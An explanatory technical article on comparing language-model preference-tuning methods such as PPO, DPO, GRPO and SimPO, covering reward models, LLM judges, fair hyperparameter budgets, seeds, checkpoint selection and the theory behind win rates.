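# Comparing preference-tuning methods head to head with reward models and LLM judges

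## What preference tuning is and how its results are scored

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model so that its answers come closer to the ones people prefer. The training data records which of two answers to the same question somebody picked. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Preference tuning is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on internet text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it beside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. According to Lambert, preference tuning mostly improves style and qualities that are hard to put into a rule, with a smaller gain in ability.

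Researchers disagree about how to rank the many methods for preference tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and reported that it did as well as or better than PPO, the established method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to later studies in which carefully tuned PPO matched or beat DPO on difficult tasks. To settle such disputes, researchers often have the tuned models answer the same prompts, then compare the answers in pairs and count the wins. Either a reward model or a judge model can pick the better answer in each pair, but the two don't always pick the same winner.

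### From example answers to a reward model

After its initial training, a language model continues text, so when asked for the capital of France, it may produce more questions about capitals instead of answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model further on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 training prompts with answers written by hired labelers. The resulting SFT model is the usual starting point for preference tuning.

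The next step is to collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that somebody preferred and an answer $y_l$ that they rejected. The SFT model usually wrote both answers. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so pairs take less work to collect. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labelers rank four to nine answers at a time (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs).

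A pair records who won, and nothing about by how much. To get from there to a score, most methods lean on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It assumes that every answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

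The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Adding ten to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 1.8 is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

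The assumption that one number per response can capture human preferences is fairly strong. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that these preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No such numbers can reproduce this cycle.

A reward model is a language model with a new final layer, so that it returns one number instead of text. Its training loss follows from the formula in a few steps. The aim is to find parameters $\phi$ under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Write $\Delta_\phi$ for the preferred answer's lead, meaning its reward minus the reward of the rejected answer. The probability of one recorded choice is then $\sigma(\Delta_\phi)$. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole data set is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, a minus sign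 turns it into something to minimize, and averaging over the pairs gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by 0.5. It then gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.62, and the loss on that pair is 0.47. Had it put the wrong answer ahead by 0.5, the loss would be 0.97. Training widens the gaps that point the right way and reverses the others. (Independence is a fiction when many pairs come out of one ranking. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling such pairs together made the reward model overfit within a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.)

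### The objective

With a reward model in hand, the goal is a policy that earns high rewards. "Policy" is the field's word for the language model under tuning, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. High reward alone would be a poor goal, though, and the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

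KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. It is estimated by drawing many answers from the tuned policy, taking the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under that policy than under the SFT model, and averaging the results. Identical models have a divergence of zero. If the policy drops answers that account for half of the SFT model's probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions, each remaining answer becomes twice as probable, and the divergence is log 2, about 0.69.

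According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of answers the reward model scores accurately and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. Without the penalty, training is more prone to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising after the answers stop improving.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the SFT model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers have rewards of 1.8 and 1.3 and are equally likely under the SFT model, the best policy makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.5, and 148 times as likely at β = 0.1.

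### How the methods pursue it

In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the policy generates new answers and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes an answer more likely if its score is higher than a second network, the value model, predicted. It also clips each update to limit how much a single step changes the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops the value model, typically a network about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments. It calculates each answer's credit by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

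In best-of-N, the model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's weights.

DPO (direct preference optimization) starts from the known form of the best policy and solves it for the reward. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the SFT model's probability, plus a term that cancels within a pair. Substituting this expression into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself, which can be minimized using only stored pairs.

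IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the same log-ratios as DPO, but its squared loss pulls the gap between the preferred and rejected answers toward a fixed target. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, which makes overfitting more likely.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains on single answers labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Its loss function draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains against losses.

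SimPO (simple preference optimization) also drops the reference model. It uses the policy's average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) as the reward, and its loss pushes the preferred answer's reward above the rejected answer's by a set margin.

| Method | Explicit reward model | Fresh answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes |
| GRPO | yes | yes |
| Best-of-N | yes | no training; N answers at the time of use |
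| DPO | no | no |
| IPO | no | no |
| KTO | no | no |
| SimPO | no | no |

The KL-penalized objective fits some of these methods better than others. SimPO has no KL term, and *InSPO* (2025) points out that IPO avoids the assumption that pairwise preferences can be reduced to a reward for each answer. The table describes only the standard versions. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran DPO online, with the policy generating new pairs during training and a reward model labeling them. They still call it DPO in their charts, so readers of a comparison have to check which version the experimenters ran.

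### Two ways of counting wins

An answer key could rank these methods on arithmetic, but most of what people ask for has no key. There are many good ways to write a cover letter, for example, and no list of them to check against. Of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, about 57 percent were open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18 percent were classification and question answering.

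People can compare such answers, but the work is slow and expensive. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened and trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Even then, labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as methods are added. Seven methods make 21 pairings, which require 10,500 comparisons at 500 prompts per pairing. If one method is retrained, people have to repeat the 3,000 comparisons that involve it.

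Researchers use models as stand-ins for human annotators. A reward model scores each answer separately. A judge model is a general language model prompted with the question, both answers and an instruction to say which is better. Some evidence suggests that a judge can do this tolerably well. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) checked its judge against three annotators on 60 items in each of two subject areas. The judge agreed with the annotators 62 to 80 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69 to 77 percent of the time. This is a small check on one kind of task, but the ranges overlap.

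The two metrics can disagree on a single prompt. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The reward model scores the PPO model's answer 1.8 and the DPO model's answer 1.3, so PPO wins the prompt by reward. The judge model compares the two answers and picks the DPO model's, so DPO wins by the judge's verdict.

The reward model and the judge disagree less than they appear to. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward lead of 0.5 means a 62 percent chance that a person would prefer the PPO answer, so the reward scores are compatible with the judge's verdict. Counting wins discards the size of the lead, since leads of 0.5 and 5 both count as one win.

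The reward win rate of PPO against DPO is the share of prompts on which PPO's answer gets the higher reward-model score. The judge win rate is the share on which the judge model picks PPO's answer. If PPO's answer scores higher on 120 of 200 prompts but the judge picks it on only 90, PPO's reward win rate is 60 percent and its judge win rate is 45 percent.

With more than two methods the results go into a grid, one grid for each metric. The figures here are invented, and show judge win rates in percent:

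| | vs PPO | vs GRPO | vs DPO | vs SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | – | 48 | 55 | 70 |
| **GRPO** | 52 | – | 56 | 71 |
| **DPO** | 45 | 44 | – | 66 |
| **SFT** | 30 | 29 | 34 | – |

Each cell gives the win rate of the method in the row against the method in the column. The 66 in the DPO row means that the judge preferred DPO's answer to the SFT model's on 66 percent of the prompts. If there are no ties, the cell for SFT against DPO is 34, so the twelve figures include only six separate results. Combining those six into one ranking takes a further step, such as fitting a strength to each method.

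Wu and colleagues published two such grids, one scored by reward and one by GPT-4's verdicts. They compared online DPO, PPO, the SFT model and their own method, P3O, a relative of PPO that learns from the difference in reward between two newly generated answers. GPT-4 preferred P3O to the SFT model on 69.3 percent of prompts and to PPO on 57.0 percent. DPO's win rate against P3O was 49.5 percent by reward, which is practically level, and 45.4 percent by GPT-4's verdicts. Yet DPO's average reward was slightly higher than P3O's, at −0.298 against −0.302. That can happen because an average, unlike a win rate, reflects the size of every lead, though differences this small may just be noise.

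## Training the methods so that the comparison is fair

A win-rate table compares trained models, and each model depends on more than the method used to train it. If a DPO model beats a PPO model, DPO may be the better method, but the DPO model may also have had a better starting model, cleaner data, or more tuning, such as thirty settings tried for DPO and two for PPO. To credit the method, experimenters have to hold these other factors constant, and it isn't always obvious what that means for methods this different.

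### The starting model and the data

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) normally has no separate SFT stage and trains on example answers and preferences at the same time. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and measured a length-controlled win rate of 14.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a judge model compares each answer with a fixed reference model's. DPO, which started from an SFT model, reached 23.4 percent. When they added an SFT stage to ORPO and kept only the preference part of its loss, its win rate rose to 24.1 percent. Without the length adjustment, DPO stayed slightly ahead, at 20.0 percent to 17.8. Most of the apparent advantage of DPO's loss had come from the SFT stage.

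Starting from a model with little SFT can also change how the methods rank. The same researchers trained SFT models on between 1 and 100 percent of about 208,000 conversations, then ran eight preference-tuning methods on each model. With 5 percent or less of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the rest. At 3 percent, ASFT, usually the weakest of the eight, beat both ORPO and SimPO. With about 10 percent or more, the methods performed nearly as well as they did with the full set.

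Starting every method from the SFT checkpoint that scores best isn't neutral either. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs from a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the SFT data. The 16-pass model scored higher than the 8-pass model before reinforcement learning, but its training later collapsed, as did the 1-pass model's. Those were reasoning tasks, but the same thing could happen to PPO in a comparison with DPO, which doesn't depend on new answers from the policy during training.

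Differences in data can easily be larger than differences between methods. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison of the two methods, using the 13B model Tülu 2 and five preference data sets. On the same data, PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than DPO's, but DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 depending on the data set. If they had given DPO the best data and PPO the worst, DPO would have scored five points higher than PPO.

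For online methods, "the same data" can only mean the same human or machine labels. PPO also learns from thousands of answers that it generates during training, and DPO has no equivalent.

### An equal number of tries

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. Examples are β and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Trying more settings tends to raise the best measured score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose two methods are equally good and every measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 3 runs will score about 0.8 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2 points too high. A method given 27 runs will therefore appear more than a point better, on average, than one given 3.

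In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to give methods equal budgets. They compared 17 methods (though their table of win rates has 18 rows) in over 3,500 training runs, which took more than 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. Every policy was a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. One task was to summarize Reddit posts, and the other used Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. For every method, they tuned the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty, and one hyperparameter specific to that method, such as the group size in GRPO. They usually chose three values for each, giving 27 combinations. They made these choices after long conversations with the methods' inventors.

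To pick the best run of each method, they first filtered by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. They then compared the chosen policies with the SFT model on 200 prompts, using a 7B Gemma model as the judge. By their own estimate the judge was right 70 percent of the time. Some of its win rates against the SFT model, in percent:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogues |
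|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of PPO, makes a sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. The version with a baseline first subtracts the expected reward. Best-of-N cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of N answers, so it changes the weights, unlike ordinary best-of-N.

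Spangher and colleagues put IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N in the top group. Including IPO is generous, since its 51 percent on dialogues is about chance. Like IPO, best-of-N cloning did well only on summaries. The order within the group means little, because 200 prompts and a judge that is wrong 30 percent of the time can't separate methods a few points apart. The DPO in this table is the online version, so its good result is not direct evidence about the usual version.

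The experiment also showed that reward can be a misleading measure of quality. Some policies went into mode collapse, repeating identical outputs, and still earned high rewards, but their win rates didn't rise to match. One bad output in the appendix is a "summary" that only repeats the fragment "increa". Because reward helped decide which runs passed the filter, a collapsed policy could in principle have displaced a better one trained with the same method, although the ROUGE score gave some protection.

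Another limit of the sweep is that most methods did best at the smallest learning rate tested. An even smaller rate might have worked better, and nobody knows which methods would have gained most from it.

### One value of β for every method

Using the same β for every method doesn't make the comparison fair, because β multiplies different quantities in different methods. In DPO it multiplies a sum over all the tokens of an answer, while in SimPO it multiplies a per-token average. For a 200-token answer, the same β therefore makes SimPO's reward 200 times less sensitive than DPO's to a change in the answer's total log-probability.

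Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β separately for each of the eight methods, after adding it to ORPO and ASFT, which originally lacked it. They tried at least six values per method, usually with several learning rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO. Tuning β rather than leaving it at 1 improved ASFT by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2.

After this treatment, most of the differences between the methods disappeared. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won between 90 and 93 percent of comparisons, and ASFT won 87 percent. With a 3B model tuned on general instructions, all eight had length-controlled win rates between 10.3 and 11.4 percent.

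One difference remained on the 8B model, where methods with pairwise losses scored higher than those with pointwise losses. The pairwise methods, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, scored between 26.8 and 28.3 percent, while the pointwise methods, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, scored between 20.8 and 23.2. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the preferred answer's score and the rejected answer's. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's down separately, even if the gap is already wide enough.

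Their explanation is that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to shift the average score of a prompt, which doesn't affect which answer scores higher. They tested this on tiny neural networks with artificial data. Pairwise losses did better in medium-sized networks, and the advantage disappeared in larger ones, which had spare capacity. This fits the language model results reasonably well, though toy networks are very different from Llama.

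The gap seems reliable. It appeared again with Mistral 7B, and it remained when they averaged each method's three best settings instead of using only the best one. They chose the settings by AlpacaEval 2 score, which inflates every method's results on that benchmark, but the pairwise methods also led by 4.9 points on ArenaHard, another benchmark with a judge model.

### Model size, seeds and the scoring rule

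By contrast, Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, fixed nearly everything except the loss. Li's framework, OXRL, runs every method with the same code, optimizer and learning rate. The main experiment covered eight algorithms and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, although only SFT and four preference methods ran at 7B. Li tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a program that counted an answer as correct if its final number matched exactly.

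At the three smaller sizes SimPO was the worst of the methods that learn from stored data. At 7B it was the best:

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The last column matters because strict scoring requires answers to follow a set format, while the looser rule takes a number from the text whatever the format. The looser rule can still give a lower score, because it may pick up a stray number after the correct one. Under the looser rule, SimPO comes fourth of five at 7B. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal, and these figures suggest that it fully accounts for SimPO's first place, although SimPO still finishes ahead of SFT under either rule. The order still depends on model size. Under the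 looser rule, SFT drops from first at 1.5B to last at 7B, and DPO rises from fourth to first.

The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated the whole model. To check whether this difference could explain the reversal, Li ran three methods at 3B with and without LoRA. SimPO scored 6.9 percent both times, and SFT and DPO changed by less than two points, so model size is the more likely cause.

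SimPO's settings may also have hurt its results. Li used a β of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, five times β, whereas SimPO's inventors recommend a margin of half β, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues. At Li's ratio, an answer pair meets the margin only when the preferred answer's tokens are, on average, about 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's ($e^5$). At the recommended ratio, they need to be only about 1.6 times as probable ($e^{0.5}$). Li used the same settings at 7B, so they can't explain the reversal by themselves, but they make it hard to attribute the poor results at small sizes to the method itself.

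Li also found a bug that other researchers' code may share. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. Li's code never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data. Three runs of DPO at 1.5B with different seeds were therefore identical, and all scored exactly 51.18 percent, which made the results look perfectly stable.

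With the bug fixed, DPO's three scores at 1.5B were 49.6, 49.4 and 48.2, and KTO's were 51.3, 53.2 and 48.9. A single run of each method could therefore have put KTO five points ahead or DPO slightly ahead. Li repeated the runs at 1.5B and some of those at 3B, but none at 7B, so the seed error on SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B is unknown. SimPO's nine-point lead over SFT at 7B is too large to be explained by the variation seen at smaller sizes.

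A separate experiment compared 20 variants of DPO at 1.5B, with five seeds each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is mostly wasted effort. That may be right, but five runs per method can miss a difference as large as the 4.1 points by which ORPO's average exceeded DPO's. Li also reports that, for 12 of the variants, all five runs ended with an identical loss, which is a symptom of the same bug and casts doubt on how independent those runs were.

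These results don't measure preferences. Li's pairs came from the models' own solutions to math problems, not from human choices, and a method that trains a model to produce the right number in the right format won't necessarily train it to write a better cover letter. The ranking didn't even carry over to harder math. At 1.5B, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K and 0.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Li's ranking therefore doesn't show which method would win a preference comparison, but the warning about seeds and model size is still useful for building a win-rate table. It applies to Spangher and colleagues, who tested only 2B policies.

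### Choosing the checkpoint

Training produces a series of saved models, or checkpoints, and only one of them enters the comparison. If the experimenters choose the PPO checkpoint with the highest training reward, PPO's reward win rate looks better than it should, and its judge win rate may look worse than an earlier checkpoint's would have. The highest reward often comes late in training, when overoptimization may already have begun, and Lambert points out that even a very well trained reward model's score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users. Standard DPO has no separate reward model during training, so the experimenters have to choose its checkpoint by a different rule.

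Selecting by a benchmark has a similar problem, because the best checkpoint depends on the benchmark. Ivison and colleagues trained a model with PPO for three passes through the prompts. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, peaked after half a pass, and its GSM8K accuracy peaked after one. A comparison scored only by a judge model would have favored the longest training and missed the declines on IFEval and GSM8K.

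Choosing a checkpoint is even harder with small models because their scores vary more during reinforcement learning, as *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, shows how much the selection rule matters by rescoring its results in several ways. Taking each run's best checkpoint, instead of a checkpoint after a fixed amount of training, added 2.0 points on average to the established methods and 1.7 to the new ones. The main results held, but the order reversed in several comparisons where the lead was less than a point. Most papers in that field don't state which rule they used.

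A reasonable procedure is to fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before training and apply it to every method, with the same number of checkpoints for each. The prompts used to choose checkpoints should be separate from the final test prompts. It also helps if the evaluator used for this choice is neither the training reward model nor the final judge.

### Sampling the answers

Sampling temperature can also make the comparison unfair when the trained models generate their test answers. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1 the model picks each token with the probability it assigns, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69 and 31. Preference tuning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so a heavily tuned policy may change little with temperature while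 an SFT model rambles more at 1 than at 0. Sampling them at different temperatures would mix this effect into the win rate. Even a shared temperature can favor one method, so it is worth repeating the comparison at a second temperature. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 0.9 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0 for ArenaHard, and the pairwise methods led on both.

The length limit matters because methods differ in how long their answers are. A limit of 256 tokens is enough for a summary of a Reddit post, but it would cut off many answers to general questions, most often those from the method with the longest answers. During PPO training, Ivison and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens and gave unfinished ones a large negative reward, around −10. PPO training therefore directly discouraged answers that ran past the limit, which DPO training did not. For the AlpacaEval tests, they allowed up to 8,192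 tokens so that a tight cutoff would not penalize either method.

Finally, the test prompts should be new to every model. If some of them were in the training data, a method that learns from stored pairs was trained on good answers to them, while PPO was trained only on the prompts and the scores of its own attempts. The overlap helps both, but not necessarily equally. It can occur when a data set is assembled from older ones. UltraFeedback, a popular preference data set, contained prompts from the TruthfulQA benchmark, so Ivison and colleagues, who tested on TruthfulQA, used a version without them.

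### Equal budgets or best effort

Experimenters can give every method the same tuning budget, or they can tune each one until it stops improving. An equal budget suits a team that can do, say, 27 runs and wants to know which method to use them on. Tuning each method until it stops improving comes closer to showing how well it can perform when experts tune it.

Equal tuning budgets put methods with many hyperparameters at a disadvantage. DPO adds one hyperparameter, β, while KTO adds three, according to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026). Trying every combination of three values per added hyperparameter and three learning rates takes 9 runs for DPO and 81 for KTO. The extra hyperparameters can also be an advantage if the budget is large enough to search them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that KTO and SimPO, two rivals of its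 own method, benefit from having more to tune.

PPO is the hardest method to compare fairly. Ivison and colleagues list more than a dozen settings for it, and small changes hurt performance. Raising the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512 cut training time from 60 hours to 12, but it also lowered the average score by 0.6 points, nearly PPO's whole lead over DPO. Spangher and colleagues varied only three of PPO's settings, so their 58 percent for PPO on summaries reflects a modest search. They concede that concentrating on a single algorithm might have given better results than their broad survey.

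Treating methods equally can mean giving each the same number of training runs or the same computing time. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, DPO took 9 hours to train, whereas PPO took three days, plus about ten hours beforehand to train its reward model. In Li's 1.5B experiments, one run of a GRPO variant used as much computing time as eight DPO runs. An equal number of runs therefore lets the more compute-intensive methods use far more computing, while equal computing time lets DPO try many more settings.

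A worse problem with best-effort tuning is that nobody can check the effort. The inventors of a method know it well and want it to win, while the baseline may get the default settings. For a win-rate table, a better default is to give each method the same number of runs, with search ranges suited to it, because readers can then see what each method was given. This doesn't show whether a losing method with many settings to tune would have done better with more work. Rerunning the winning settings with several new seeds removes much of the luck from the search results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, follows the related practice of publishing the mean, the variance and the seeds.

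Publishing more than the best run also helps. On the 8B model in the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO's best setting reached 28.25 percent and IPO's 28.18, so ORPO is ahead if only the top result counts. Averaged over each method's three best settings, IPO has 27.1 percent and ORPO 25.7. A team with the time to find ORPO's best setting loses nothing by choosing ORPO, but IPO is safer for a team that expects only to get close to the best setting.

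## What a reward-model score measures

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it takes a few steps to turn its scores into a comparison of two methods. First, score both methods' answers to every prompt. Then subtract within each prompt. If method A answers prompt $x_i$ with $y_i^A$ and method B answers it with $y_i^B$, A's lead on that prompt is

$$d_i = r(x_i, y_i^A) - r(x_i, y_i^B)$$

Averaging the leads gives the mean reward gap, and the share of positive leads is the reward win rate:

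$$\text{mean reward gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{reward win rate} = \frac{\#\{i : d_i > 0\}}{n}$$

Win rate and mean score gap can pick different winners, as they narrowly did for online DPO and P3O. Suppose A's answer scores 0.1 higher than B's on four prompts and 2.0 lower on a fifth. A wins 80 percent of the prompts, but the mean gap is (4 × 0.1 − 2.0)/5 = −0.32, which puts B ahead. If A's fifth answer contained dangerous advice, the mean gap reflects a serious fault that the win rate counts as just one loss. But if the reward model gave a good answer a low score because of its unusual format, B is ahead on the mean only because of that scoring error.

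The Bradley-Terry formula converts each lead into a probability. A lead of 0.1 means a 52 percent chance that a person would prefer A's answer, and a deficit of 2.0 means a 12 percent chance. A's average chance over the five prompts is 44 percent. The odds were close to even on the four prompts A won, but each counted as a full win in the reward win rate.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of a lead this small. A user asks why leaves change color in autumn. One answer is long and nicely formatted but includes a made-up "autumn hormone", and the other is short and correct. The reward model FsfairX scores the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. By the formula, the false answer has only a 50.4 percent chance of being preferred.

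Reporting both metrics is best. If they rank the methods differently, a histogram of the leads will usually show why, and the answers with the largest leads are worth reading.

### Why only differences carry information

The subtraction has to happen within each prompt because of how reward models learn. Take a reward model $r$ and add to each score an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The new model's loss on a preference pair is

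$$-\log\sigma\big([r(x,y_w)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_l)+c(x)]\big) = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The added amount cancels in every pair, so the average loss over the data set stays the same. A reward model that adds 10 to all answers about cooking and subtracts 3 from all answers about law fits the data exactly as well as one that does neither. The preference data can't determine these offsets, which depend on things like the model's starting weights.

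If two methods answer the same prompts, the offsets cancel and the difference between their average rewards equals the mean reward gap. The offsets don't cancel across different prompts, so a policy that averages 1.2 on cooking questions and 0.4 on legal questions isn't necessarily worse at law.

The term that cancels in DPO's derivation is an offset of this kind. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer to the prompt, so nobody can compute it in practice.

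Scores from different reward models aren't comparable either, because they can differ in scale as well as offset. Doubling all of a model's rewards changes the loss, since a lead of 0.5 becomes a lead of 1 and the predicted preference rises from 62 to 73 percent. The data therefore fixes a scale for each reward model, but that scale varies between data sets. If the labelers often disagreed, the best-fitting leads are small. Some developers train reward models on absolute ratings, such as marks out of five, instead of pairs. That fixes the offset, but the scores are then in units of that rating scale.

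### The argument for win rates

Another way to evaluate a policy is to check how often it gives the preferred answer in a stored pair a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that, under two conditions, the only valid evaluation is a form of win rate.

The set-up has a distribution of prompts, the model under evaluation, a rival model, and the probability that people prefer one given answer to another. The first condition, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, with one prompt and one fixed answer from each model. In that case, the evaluation must be a strictly increasing function $h$ of the probability that people prefer the model's answer to the rival's, such as the probability itself.

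The second condition, prevalence-consistency, requires answers to count in proportion to how often they occur. If a model gives one answer 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the score of a model that always gives the first answer plus 0.3 times the score of a model that always gives the second. The same rule applies to the mix of prompts and to the rival's answers.

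The proof is short. Any model that chooses among a list of answers is a weighted mix of models that each always give the same answer. The rival and the set of prompts can be broken up in the same way. By the second condition, the evaluation is then a weighted sum over single cases, and by the first condition each case contributes $h$ of its preference probability. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

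where $y$ is the model's answer and $y_0$ is the rival's. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. A model whose common answer (70 percent) beats the rival 60 percent of the time, and whose rarer answer (30 percent) beats it 90 percent of the time, has a win rate of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 69 percent.

Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second condition. A policy can rank the two stored answers correctly and still give most of its probability to a third answer that is worse than both. DPO's loss is also unreliable. Zhang and Ranganath construct a case with three possible answers in which the policy with the better DPO loss has the lower win rate.

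The mean reward gap is a valid measure if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because one response's reward lead over another then equals the log-odds that people prefer it, log(p/(1−p)), which strictly increases with the probability p. But Bradley-Terry is a strong assumption. Under it, if people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, they must prefer A to C about 78 percent of the time, and real preferences don't have to fit this pattern.

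Strictly speaking, the reward win rate doesn't qualify as a measure of human preference. It counts only which response gets the higher reward, so a 51 percent chance of being preferred and a 99 percent chance count as the same win, and the function isn't strictly increasing in that probability. It qualifies only if the reward model itself is the annotator whose preferences matter. Averaging the predicted probabilities, as in the 44 percent above, avoids the problem.

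The theorem also leaves the choice of $h$ open, which can decide the winner. If A leads by 1 on four prompts and trails by 5 on a fifth, its average predicted win probability is 59 percent, but its mean gap is −0.2. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under Bradley-Terry, every $h$ has the same ideal policy, one that gives only the highest-reward answers. Real policies fall short of that ideal in different ways, so their ranking can depend on $h$.

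The theorem doesn't account for the strength of a preference. Everyone might prefer an answer because its wording is slightly clearer, or because the other answer recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. The probability is 100 percent in both cases, so no choice of $h$ can distinguish them. The theorem also counts answers in proportion to how often they occur, which rules out extra weight for rare disasters and any credit for varied answers.

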